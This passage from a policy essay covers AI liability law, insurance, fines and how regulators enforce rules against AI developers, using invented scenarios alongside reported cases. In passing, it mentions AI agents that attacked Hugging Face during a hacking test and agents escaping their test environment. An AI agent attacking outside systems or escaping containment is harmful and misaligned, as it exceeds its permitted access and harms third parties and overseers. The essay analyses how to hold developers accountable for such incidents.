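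To run this experiment, the family's experts would need the exact version of the model, the hidden instructions it was given, and whatever it had stored about the user. All of these are on the company's computers. The user's own copy of the chat is not enough, and the version now on sale may behave quite differently. The family can get the missing material through discovery only if the company has kept it.

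Experts can sometimes compare a chatbot's responses before and after an update. The family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). If his earlier conversations survive, experts could compare how the older model and GPT-4o responded to similar messages. But he may have been less unwell then, which would make the comparison less reliable.

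A plaintiff who proves that a defect produced the answer still has to connect the answer to the death. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI blames misuse of ChatGPT in the Raines' case and says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides can use that figure, since it suggests that the safeguards worked repeatedly, but also that the system had over a hundred occasions to recognise a boy in danger and kept talking to him.

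Mukherjee and Chang argue that autonomous agents make these problems worse, because an agent that devises its own plan obscures the link between a human decision and the harm. They propose that courts examine how the system works as indirect evidence of human fault. For instance, courts would use its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, which is sensible because people chose the safeguards. Their use of an agent's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent is less convincing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their goal very persistently, but that is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI intended.

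### The EU's revised product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, is meant to make some claims easier to prove. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by then. It treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

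In the invented case of the man in Lyon who died because software closed his emergency call, his family would first have to present enough evidence to make their claim against the firm that built the software plausible. The court could then order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This is narrower than US discovery but a large change in countries where claimants have had little access to a defendant's files. The judge can also protect trade secrets and require the firm to present technical evidence in a form that people can understand.

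The family doesn't always have to prove the defect. The court must presume one if:

- the firm fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose;
- the family shows that the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If the case is so complex that the family still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, they only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to the death, is likely. The firm can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

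The directive's preamble cites a product that lacks a legally required logging function as an example of breaking safety rules. A maker that ignores the AI Act's logging duty would therefore be easier to sue. If the maker logged the calls but lawfully deleted the logs after six months, the family would get less help, because a court can only order the firm to disclose evidence it still has. The family would probably have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, which national courts may interpret differently. In most member states, the firm can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of frontier models will surely use this defence, since researchers still poorly understand how these models work internally.

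### The gap left by the AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whom the product rules leave out. For claims under national law that depend on fault, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year.

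The rejected job applicant loses most from the withdrawal. The Product Liability Directive does not allow claims for discrimination alone or for purely financial loss. She can still sue the employer under equality law, where the employer must disprove discrimination once she establishes facts that suggest it. Getting those facts is difficult. In a 2012 case brought by a rejected applicant named Galina Meister, the EU's highest court held that she had no right to see the employer's information about the person it hired, though judges could count a refusal to give any information against the employer. Data protection law may also entitle an applicant to an explanation of an automated decision. These laws give a determined applicant with a lawyer a workable route, but the withdrawn directive would have given her a more direct one.

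Companies also cannot claim under the product rules, which allow claims only by natural persons. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a business in Paris, the business would have had to rely on French law, without the directive's presumptions.

### How an insurer could act as an overseer

An insurer that pays for a developer's accidents has a reason to prevent them. Before selling a policy, it can ask how the developer tests its models and send an expert to check. It can charge more if safeguards are poor, require specific safeguards as a condition of cover, and inspect again before renewal. Insurers did this with steam boilers in the nineteenth century, and some cyber insurers now refuse to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password.

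Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs other people $200 million. A policy that covers the full amount would cost the insurer an average of $2 million a year in claims. If isolating the hacking tests halves the risk, the expected cost falls by $1 million, and the insurer can pass on some of the saving as a lower premium. The developer then has a financial reason to isolate the tests even if no regulator inspects it.

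If the policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer's expected cost is only $500,000, and halving the risk saves it $250,000, although the benefit to potential victims is still $1 million. Insurers give the weakest incentives to prevent the largest accidents because they rarely agree to cover them in full. They also have to estimate the chance of an accident, 1% in this example, which is easy for car crashes and very hard for a kind of accident that has happened only a few times.

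An insurer has more reason to catch a false report than the auditors in Gujarat did before the experiment there, because it loses money if it believes one. But insurers compete for customers, and one that inspects less may attract more of them. Insurers also have little reason to inform the public. An insurer that finds a serious fault can raise the premium or refuse to renew without telling anyone else, and when someone sues, it will often prefer a confidential settlement.

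### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, which could affect an ordinary business whose website has a chatbot. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

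Insurers mainly fear that many customers will claim at once. A fire at one factory doesn't usually cause fires at others, but a faulty update to a popular model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day. An insurer can survive one very large claim more easily than ten thousand medium-sized ones that it had priced as independent risks.

Other insurers saw an opportunity to sell cover for AI risks. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from underperforming AI tools through a company called Armilla, which assesses a model before cover begins. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched publicly that July, combines a safety standard for AI agents with testing and insurance. These policies come closer to oversight than an exclusion does, because the customer has to show someone how the system works. However, they are mainly for businesses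 that build or use AI products, and finding that a customer service agent is safe reveals little about what a frontier developer is testing internally.

AI developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million in coverage for AI risks by October 2025. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors five times as much, $1.5 billion, to settle one copyright case. A developer that pays most of its own losses has a strong reason to avoid them, but insurers have little reason to inspect it.

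### The case against relying on liability

Private suits work best when one person has suffered a serious injury and can identify who caused it. Many harms from AI don't fit this description. A hiring tool may slightly reduce the chances of a million applicants, none of whom has lost enough to justify a lawsuit. US courts can combine such claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who says that software helped reject him for more than 100 jobs won permission in 2025 to notify other applicants over 40 who might join his age discrimination case. But somebody must first suspect that the software caused the harm. If a developer skips a test for biological risks and nothing goes wrong, there is usually nobody with an injury to sue over.

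At the other extreme, an accident could cause more damage than the developer and its insurers can pay for. A company that would go bankrupt after a $50 billion loss has no further financial reason to prevent a $500 billion one.

Contracts also keep cases out of court, because many AI companies' terms require customers to take disputes to arbitration, a private process with less discovery and no public file. In September 2025 a Texas mother told a US Senate committee that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration under terms her son accepted at 15, and that the company said those terms limited its liability to $100. An arbitration clause wouldn't normally bind a third party that never agreed to it, such as Hugging Face, and courts may refuse to enforce one against a child. But contesting the clause still takes time and money that a family may not have, and if the company wins that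 dispute, the evidence may never become public.

Delay is probably the most common problem. Authors first sued OpenAI over copyright in mid-2023, but the final briefs on whether the combined cases could be decided without a trial were not due until 16 October 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How OpenAI may face a day of reckoning* (2026). Developers replace their models much faster. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, within weeks of the order that paused the Raines' case and the others.

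## Sanctions and how large they need to be

Once a court or regulator has established a breach, it can, depending on the law, fine the developer, charge it for each day it fails to comply, or order it to change its practices, take a model off the market or destroy the model. It can sometimes take action against executives too, and almost any official finding brings bad publicity. Authorities have used all of these measures against technology companies, but some of the best-known fines on AI companies were overturned on appeal or never collected.

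### Fines and daily penalties

A fine costs a developer money only if the authority can collect it. Clearview AI, a US company, copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police forces. European data protection authorities fined it roughly €100 million in total, and by April 2025 it had paid nothing, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty lets an EU country collect this kind of fine in the United States. When the Greek consulate in New York tried to deliver Greece's decision, nobody from the company came to receive it. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025) reports that an Italian commissioner was still asking the FTC to help formally notify Clearview of a 2022 fine.

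Daily penalties are meant to make delay expensive. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* notes that France imposed an extra penalty when Clearview failed to comply with its order. The French authority had threatened €100,000 a day and in 2023 demanded €5.2 million, but a company that ignores a €20 million fine can ignore that demand too. The Dutch authority chose a better target when it warned Dutch organisations that they could face penalties for using Clearview, since those organisations do have assets in the Netherlands.

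Daily penalties for AI developers are still rare. New York's RAISE Act sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting amounts. But it expressly empowers the Commission only to impose fines, so a developer would probably contest a daily penalty from the Commission.

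More than four years after the UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview, the two sides were still arguing in court about whether the Commissioner had the power to do so. The Commissioner imposed the £7.5 million fine in May 2022, as ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) recounts. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely disagreed in October 2025. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes a three-day hearing in October 2026 on whether Clearview monitors people in the UK or only helps its customers to do so, and whether working for foreign governments takes it outside British data protection law.

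OpenAI dealt with its regulators and still escaped a fine. Italy's data protection authority fined it €15 million in November 2024 over ChatGPT's handling of personal data, but a Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish authority recognised its Dublin subsidiary as one in February 2024. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the Italian authority should then have transferred the unfinished case to Ireland. The judge therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

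Italy could easily have collected the fine if it had won, because the court had suspended it on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which OpenAI did in May 2025. A similar condition would be useful in any long appeal, although a court can impose one only on a company that takes part in the case.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count omits the €5 million fine that Italy imposed in 2025 on the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, but the general point is fair. The AI Act avoids the problem that defeated the Italian case, because only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a developer can't change its regulator by opening an office in another member state. The Act does not solve the problem of collecting a fine from a company with no assets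 in Europe.

Figures on GDPR enforcement as a whole look even worse. PPC Land reports that 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine and that, according to the campaign group noyb, Ireland had collected 0.6% of its fines on major companies. Neither figure shows how likely a serious violator is to pay, because many complaints are minor or unfounded and Ireland may still collect billions if it wins the pending appeals.

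### Orders to change or withdraw a product

An order to change a product can stop harmful conduct without anyone having to calculate a fine, which is partly why California is seeking such an order against OpenAI. But a later administration can undo the order. In December 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering any service that generates reviews or testimonials. The agency had argued that the tool was likely to be used only to produce fake reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*.

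Emergency orders have worked faster than fines. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's authority temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and the company suspended ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the authority agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI made a list of changes, and the service returned at the end of the month. The authority later accused OpenAI of failing to carry out one of the changes, an information campaign, so compliance may have been incomplete. Even so, the ban produced changes in a month, whereas the fine for much the same conduct took 19 months and did not stand.

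Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 now lets the European Commission impose urgent interim measures against general-purpose models even before it opens proceedings. The regulation doesn't specify when these measures expire. EU competition law, by contrast, requires interim measures to last for a stated period, which the Commission can renew. A fixed period would be sensible here too, since a temporary ban could otherwise outlast the model's commercial life.

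Developers have grounds to challenge this power. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write detailed procedures for imposing fines, and a developer could argue that banning a model goes well beyond procedure. Article 101 also lists the conduct that the Commission may fine, which includes disobeying a request under Article 93 (covering withdrawals and recalls) but does not expressly include disobeying an interim measure. Until a court settles the question, officials would be safer using Article 93 wherever they have time.

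Removing a product from the market cuts off its revenue there immediately, and the authority doesn't have to collect a fine. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. Both restored access within weeks. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) questions whether such broad bans meet the human rights tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. An order to switch off only image editing would have met much of this objection, because people could have kept using the rest of the chatbot. Removal from the EU market would not threaten a company like Clearview, which says it has no customers there.

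### Destroying the model

A model deletion order requires a developer to destroy what it built with data it had no right to use. The FTC first issued one in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. According to Mintz (2024), the order covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. The order could hardly change the consultancy's behaviour, because the firm had already gone bankrupt.

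The next case was against Everalbum, a working business that ran a photo storage app. It allegedly told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. The feature was on by default for most users. Under a 2021 settlement, the FTC required the company to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and the models it had developed with users' photos. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" (quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*). He pointed out that earlier settlements had let companies keep such technology. The company, now called Paravision, still sells facial recognition.

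The FTC has since become less keen on deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that the settlement required neither payment nor deletion. The same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out.

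Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, then deleted 3 million photos and the models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It did not say how many models there were or how long it had used them. A company that deletes a model twelve years after obtaining the data may already have earned most of what the model was worth. The FTC could not have offset those earnings with a fine, because it had no authority to impose one for the alleged violations.

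An order to delete data can devastate a company that depends on one dataset. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argues such an order could end its business. For a frontier developer, the loss might be out of proportion to the offence, since a small amount of unlawful data could force it to delete a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. If the developer has published the weights, deleting its own copy achieves almost nothing. Deletion also destroys evidence that investigators may need, such as the research model behind the July attack. A better order would bar the company from using the model and require a third party to keep an encrypted copy until all investigations had finished.

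### Executives and publicity

Shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine, and the executive who approved the violation may have left by the time the company is fined. Personal liability penalizes that executive directly. In the Cambridge Analytica case, the FTC also bound the former chief executive, Alexander Nix, and the app developer, Aleksandr Kogan, to orders restricting how they did business. The Dutch data protection authority has investigated whether it can hold Clearview's directors personally liable, Solomon reports. Personal liability could matter even though Clearview has no European assets, because its directors may want to travel to Europe or work there.

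A chief executive who is liable only for risks she knew about has a reason to discourage staff from writing to her about them. A better rule would also make her responsible for maintaining a system that brings serious warnings to her attention.

Publicity was the main purpose of at least one Clearview fine. Greek officials chose the maximum of €20 million for its symbolic weight, and one told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment." Publicity works better against companies that need the public's trust than against Clearview, which sells to police forces. Authorities can also order publicity directly. The Italian decision against OpenAI required a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, which might have hurt the company more than the €15 million fine. The Rome court annulled the campaign order along with the fine.

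### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to calculate an adequate penalty in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a violation earns a company an amount G, and the company then has to pay a penalty F with probability p. On average, it gains G − pF. If the company cares only about its average profit, the penalty deters it when

pF > G, or equivalently F > G ÷ p.

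For an AI developer, p is the probability that the first four steps of accountability all succeed. Each step has its own probability, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, and p is their product. Suppose the invented developer that skipped its biology test faces these chances:

- a record of what it did exists: 0.8;
- an official obtains the record: 0.6;
- the official understands it: 0.5;
- a court or regulator establishes a breach: 0.7.

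Then p = 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.168, or about one in six. If launching without the test earns the company an extra $200 million, the fine has to exceed $200 million ÷ 0.168, which is about $1.19 billion. Although each step has at least a 50% chance of success, the fine must be about six times the gain.

If a new law gives officials better access to records and raises the second probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the product rises to 0.252 and the necessary fine falls by a third, to about $794 million. The legislature doesn't have to change the maximum fine. In this example, hiring experts who never misread a log would have a larger effect, because raising the third probability from 0.5 to 1 would halve the necessary fine.

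The fine must be larger still if collection is uncertain or delayed. If the authority has an 80% chance of collecting the money, p falls to about 0.134 and the fine must exceed roughly $1.49 billion. If collection is certain but takes five years, and the company can earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine must exceed about $1.92 billion.

The formula also shows a limit of model deletion. If deletion would take away a $200 million gain, but the company has only a 16.8% chance of losing it, the expected loss is $33.6 million. Deletion deters only if it costs the company much more than the violation earned, or if the company is very likely to get caught.

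These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers. Managers also don't decide purely by expected profit, as Becker's company does. Some fear a ruinous fine more than its expected cost would suggest, and many would run the test because they don't want to help anyone make a biological weapon. Becker wanted to minimise the total cost of crime and enforcement, so his penalty depends on the harm to others as well as the offender's gain. If skipping the test exposes the public to an expected loss of $1 billion, it is risky to set a penalty that only just cancels the company's estimated gain of $200 million, because a small underestimate of that gain would leave the company better off skipping the test.

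### What the laws allow

The table shows the largest gain that each maximum could deter if p were 0.168.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it could deter |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $168,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $168,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $504,000 |
| EU AI Act, developer with $1 billion turnover | $30 million | about $5 million |
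| EU AI Act, developer with $50 billion turnover | $1.5 billion | $252 million |

Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in less than eleven minutes. The state penalties would be cheap even for a far smaller developer. One with $500 million in annual revenue takes in almost $10 million a week. If delaying a launch by a week to run a test costs it even a tenth of that, it gains more by skipping the test than it can expect to lose in penalties.

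Legislators originally proposed larger maximum penalties. An analysis for the California Assembly records that amendments reduced SB 53's maximum from $10 million. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Of these proposals, only SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had maximums that grew with the size of the project. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the bill would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $500 million, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million.

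The small state fines can still deter breaches that are easy to see. Anyone can check whether a company has published its safety framework, so p is close to 1, and the company gains little by not publishing. The fines are weakest against skipping a test, because the company gains more and can hide the breach more easily. California might also count several violations in one episode. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) penalises failing to report an incident, making a false statement and breaking one's own framework, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. But it would take about 1,190 violations to reach the fine in the example. The penalty also covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that conceals an incident doesn't face it.

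The EU's maximum is much closer to the fine needed in the example. A 3% cap reaches $1.19 billion when a developer's worldwide turnover is about $40 billion. The cap is based on turnover "in the preceding financial year". Article 101 doesn't specify which event the year must precede, but similar wording in EU competition law refers to the year before the Commission's decision. The choice of year matters a lot for AI developers because they are growing so fast. On that reading, if a developer's turnover rose from $15 billion in 2025 to $40 billion in 2026, its maximum fine would be $450 million for a decision in 2026 and $1.2 billion for one in 2027. Delay would therefore raise the cap, but it would also give the company longer to profit from the violation.

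An annualised figure projects recent revenue over a full year, so OpenAI's actual turnover for 2026 will probably be well below $50 billion, which would put its cap for a decision in 2027 well below $1.5 billion. The alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for developers with a turnover below €500 million. Revenue in the preceding calendar year also matters under the state laws, but only for deciding whether a developer counts as large.

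The Commission will rarely impose the maximum fine. It has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice, and it has to keep the fine proportionate. A company deciding whether to skip a test will weigh the fine it expects to pay, which may be a small fraction of the maximum.

### Companies that hide evidence or cannot pay

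Raising the fine F can reduce p, because a larger fine gives the developer more reason to hide evidence. Suppose the fine is $1.19 billion and the developer can halve the chance that officials obtain its log, from 0.6 to 0.3, by moving safety discussions into unrecorded calls and having lawyers supervise every test. These precautions cut its expected penalty from $200 million to $100 million, so it could gain by spending up to $100 million on them. With a maximum fine of $1 million, they would save it only $84,000. Large fines therefore need to come with duties to keep records and equally heavy penalties for destroying or withholding them.

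Judges may also become more cautious as fines grow. A court that would readily fine a developer $1 million for a missing test might demand much stronger proof before imposing a $1 billion fine, which would lower the fourth probability in the example.

A company also can't lose more than it has, a limit the economist Steven Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an authority can reach $300 million of a developer's assets, and the probability of a penalty, p, is 0.168. The developer's expected penalty can't exceed $50.4 million, whether the court fines it $300 million or $3 billion. To deter a violation worth $200 million to the developer, p would have to exceed two-thirds. For small developers, authorities therefore have to rely on better detection, compulsory insurance, or checks before a model's release.

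The effect of a financial sanction depends on how much money can be collected, which can be much less than the company owns. Clearview had US government contracts while European authorities were failing to collect from it. It was also short of cash in the US and could not afford a large payment to settle a privacy lawsuit there. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that instead gave the people in Clearview's database a 23% stake in the company, so they stand to gain if the company they sued succeeds.

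### A limit on penalties in contracts

Private contracts can also contain penalties, but courts restrict them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how large a penalty courts will enforce when a company promises a client that its AI service has competent human backup. The paper does not argue for a cap on public fines.

A client can't easily check whether a provider still employs people who could take over if the AI fails. The provider can reassure the client by promising to pay a large sum if the work goes wrong, since a company without such people could not afford to make that promise. As in Becker's formula, the sum has to be larger when failures are harder to prove. If a job is worth $1 million and the client can prove only half of all failures, the provider has to promise $2 million. But the promise is worth only as much as the provider can pay and a court will enforce.

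US courts generally enforce a promised payment only if it is a reasonable estimate of the client's loss. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling, English courts will enforce a larger payment unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the client. Bauer argues that this can produce two stable outcomes. If everyone expects courts to enforce large promises, the promises show which providers have real backup, and courts see an interest worth protecting. The promises show nothing if everyone expects courts to enforce only the actual loss, so courts have no such interest to protect and no reason to change.

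If insurers withdraw, providers can't back large promises, and the market may settle into the second outcome and stay there after insurance returns. In the version that Bauer calibrated to England, a withdrawal that cuts available funds to 1.5 times the value of the job has a permanent effect if it lasts three periods, but no lasting effect if it lasts one.

A computer has checked the core of the mathematics, including the irreversibility result, so those conclusions follow from the assumptions. The assumptions about courts are much less secure. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest, yet the model depends on judges doing so exactly when the promise would work as a signal in the market. He calibrated the main parameters from legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from data, and he discloses that he runs a compliance advisory firm.

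Even if the model is right, the potential loss is modest. Bauer puts the cost of getting stuck no higher than the cost of drafting a different kind of clause, such as one that makes the price depend on the result. The paper gives legislators no reason to keep public fines low, because a statute sets its own maximum and does not depend on what contract judges expect. Shavell's limit, however, applies to both contract clauses and public fines.

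### Discounts for companies that report themselves

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell propose that companies that confess should pay slightly less than they would pay on average by staying silent. This gives regulators more information without giving up deterrence.

Suppose the authority raises the fine in the biology example to $1.25 billion. With p at 0.168, a company that skips the test and says nothing expects to pay $210 million. If the authority offers a fixed penalty of $205 million to any company that reports itself, a company that has already skipped the test will report, because doing so saves it $5 million on average. Skipping the test still loses money, since the $205 million penalty exceeds the $200 million gain. The authority learns about every such violation instead of about one in six, and saves the cost of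 investigating.

A developer has a financial reason to report its own breach only if the fine is cut by about 84%. If California charged the full $1 million for a self-reported breach, the developer would pay $1 million by confessing and an average of $168,000 by saying nothing. In five cases out of six, the alternative to the discount is no penalty at all, though the discount will look like a favour to a guilty company.

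The offer has to expire before officials obtain the evidence. Otherwise, the developer could skip the test and confess only if officials obtained its log, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Its expected penalty would be 0.48 × $205 million, or about $98 million, and the violation would be profitable again.

Reporting also has costs that the authority doesn't control. The nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September used the company's own account of its test in the complaint. If a confession to a regulator leads to $50 million in private claims that would not otherwise have arisen, a $5 million advantage isn't enough to make reporting worthwhile. The authority could keep reports confidential for a time or offer a larger discount, but a larger discount would weaken deterrence unless the authority also raised the full fine. The scheme also does nothing about a developer that never looked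 for a problem.

### Escalating step by step

Becker's approach assumes that every company weighs the expected penalty for breaking a rule against the expected gain. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite observe that companies have different motives, and that the same company may have several. Some want to comply and will resent a regulator that begins with threats, while others will exploit one that relies only on persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose an enforcement pyramid. The regulator begins at the wide base with persuasion, moves up to warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties if the company doesn't cooperate, and can finally suspend or revoke its licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Most cases end near the base because companies know that the regulator can impose the harsher penalties above it.

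The AI Act has most of these layers, from informal dialogue up to withdrawal of a model from the market. The AI Office's mild first letters in August fit the theory well. California has a large gap between SB 53's small penalties and a major lawsuit under other laws.

Critics, including Robert Baldwin and Julia Black in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), object that escalating sanctions one step at a time is unsuitable when a single failure could be catastrophic. They also argue that it wastes time on companies that do not intend to cooperate, and assumes that the regulator deals with each company often enough to judge its attitude. Lawyers add that two companies may receive different penalties for the same breach because one was more agreeable.

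The first objection, that escalating step by step is too slow, is the most serious for frontier AI. If each step took three months, the Commission would need more than a year to get from an informal conversation to a ban, and the developer could replace the model several times before then. In 2023 Italy started with an emergency ban and eased its response when OpenAI agreed to make changes. This got results within weeks. An authority could combine the two approaches by choosing its first step according to the possible harm. A late summary would call for a letter, while agents escaping their test environment would justify interim measures on the first day.

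Escalation also depends on companies believing that a severe penalty could follow. Clearview could ignore European warnings because it expected nothing worse, whereas Gujarat's polluting plants knew that the regulator could close them.

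## Which institutional designs make the links hold

Even a regulator with harsh penalties, like Gujarat's, needs truthful information about where to use them. Any government that oversees AI developers must also connect evidence to consequences. It must decide whether one body both investigates and punishes, whether examiners have access all the time or only after an incident, who pays them, which events force someone to act, and who checks the regulator. Governments have tried most of these options in aviation, nuclear power and banking, sometimes with fatal results.

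### Should the investigator also punish?

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents but can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. It works out the probable cause and recommends changes, and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides whether to require them. Federal law keeps the Board's findings of probable cause out of lawsuits for damages. Victims' families can use the facts investigators gathered, but they need their own experts to argue what caused the crash. An airline can therefore help the Board without contributing to an official finding that a jury will hear.

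The Board also lets the manufacturer and airline under investigation take part, because their engineers know the aircraft best. But it excludes lawyers and insurers, controls the scope and writes the conclusions alone. When METR's team went to OpenAI, the company chose the dates, and the questions needed its approval. A board on the aviation model could have had the same OpenAI engineers explain the logs, and still asked why the on-call team let the hacking test run on 27 June.

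The weakness of separation is that others can ignore the investigator. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, the Board recommended technology that automatically stops trains. Congress did not require it until 2008, after 25 people died in a crash near Los Angeles, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. Federal law does require the transport department to answer the Board's recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal.

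If one body oversees developers, gathers the evidence and enforces the rules, as the European Commission does under the AI Act, no evidence gets lost between offices. But developers then have reason to treat even an informal question as the start of an enforcement case, and officials who have spent years building a case are badly placed to notice that it is weak.

California's SB 53 gives review and enforcement to different offices, but it doesn't make it safer for companies to be candid. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, reviews incident reports, and only the attorney general can sue. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that either office may share the reports with the legislature and the governor, so the attorney general can also have the reports. SB 53 doesn't protect a developer from having its own report used against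 it.

Aviation has a better model for near misses. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before the FAA sees the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. Removing names would not work for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that a description of the incident would often identify the company. A legislature could instead bar officials from using the report in a penalty case but let them prove the facts with other evidence.

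### Access before anything goes wrong

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors permanently at nuclear plants. The operator must give them the same access as regular employees and must not warn staff that an inspector is coming. Because the inspectors are there every day, they see how people work when nobody has prepared for a visit. The EU's new rules allow similar employee-level access for evaluations of AI models.

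Inspectors stationed at a plant can still miss a danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had inspectors at the plant throughout. Signs had appeared for years, including rust particles that kept clogging filters, but neither the company nor the inspectors had connected them. Inspectors who work beside the same people for years may also come to see the plant as the company does, so the NRC limits how long they stay at one site.

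More inspections don't necessarily help either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) explains more fully the inspection experiment in Gujarat, whose preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. Doubling the inspections at randomly chosen plants raised compliance only slightly. The extra visits were random, and they found fewer extreme polluters than the visits that officials chose. When officials used their own judgement, they inspected half the plants less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Using a model, the researchers estimate that these targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

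The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but its implication for AI is sensible. An official with two specialists should send them to investigate incident reports, whistleblower claims and odd test results. Random checks are still useful for deterring auditors from cheating.

Waiting for an incident is cheaper and spares developers that have done nothing wrong. But the evidence may be gone by then, and outsiders have to learn during an emergency how the company's systems work. Waiting also misses the skipped biology test, because there is no incident.

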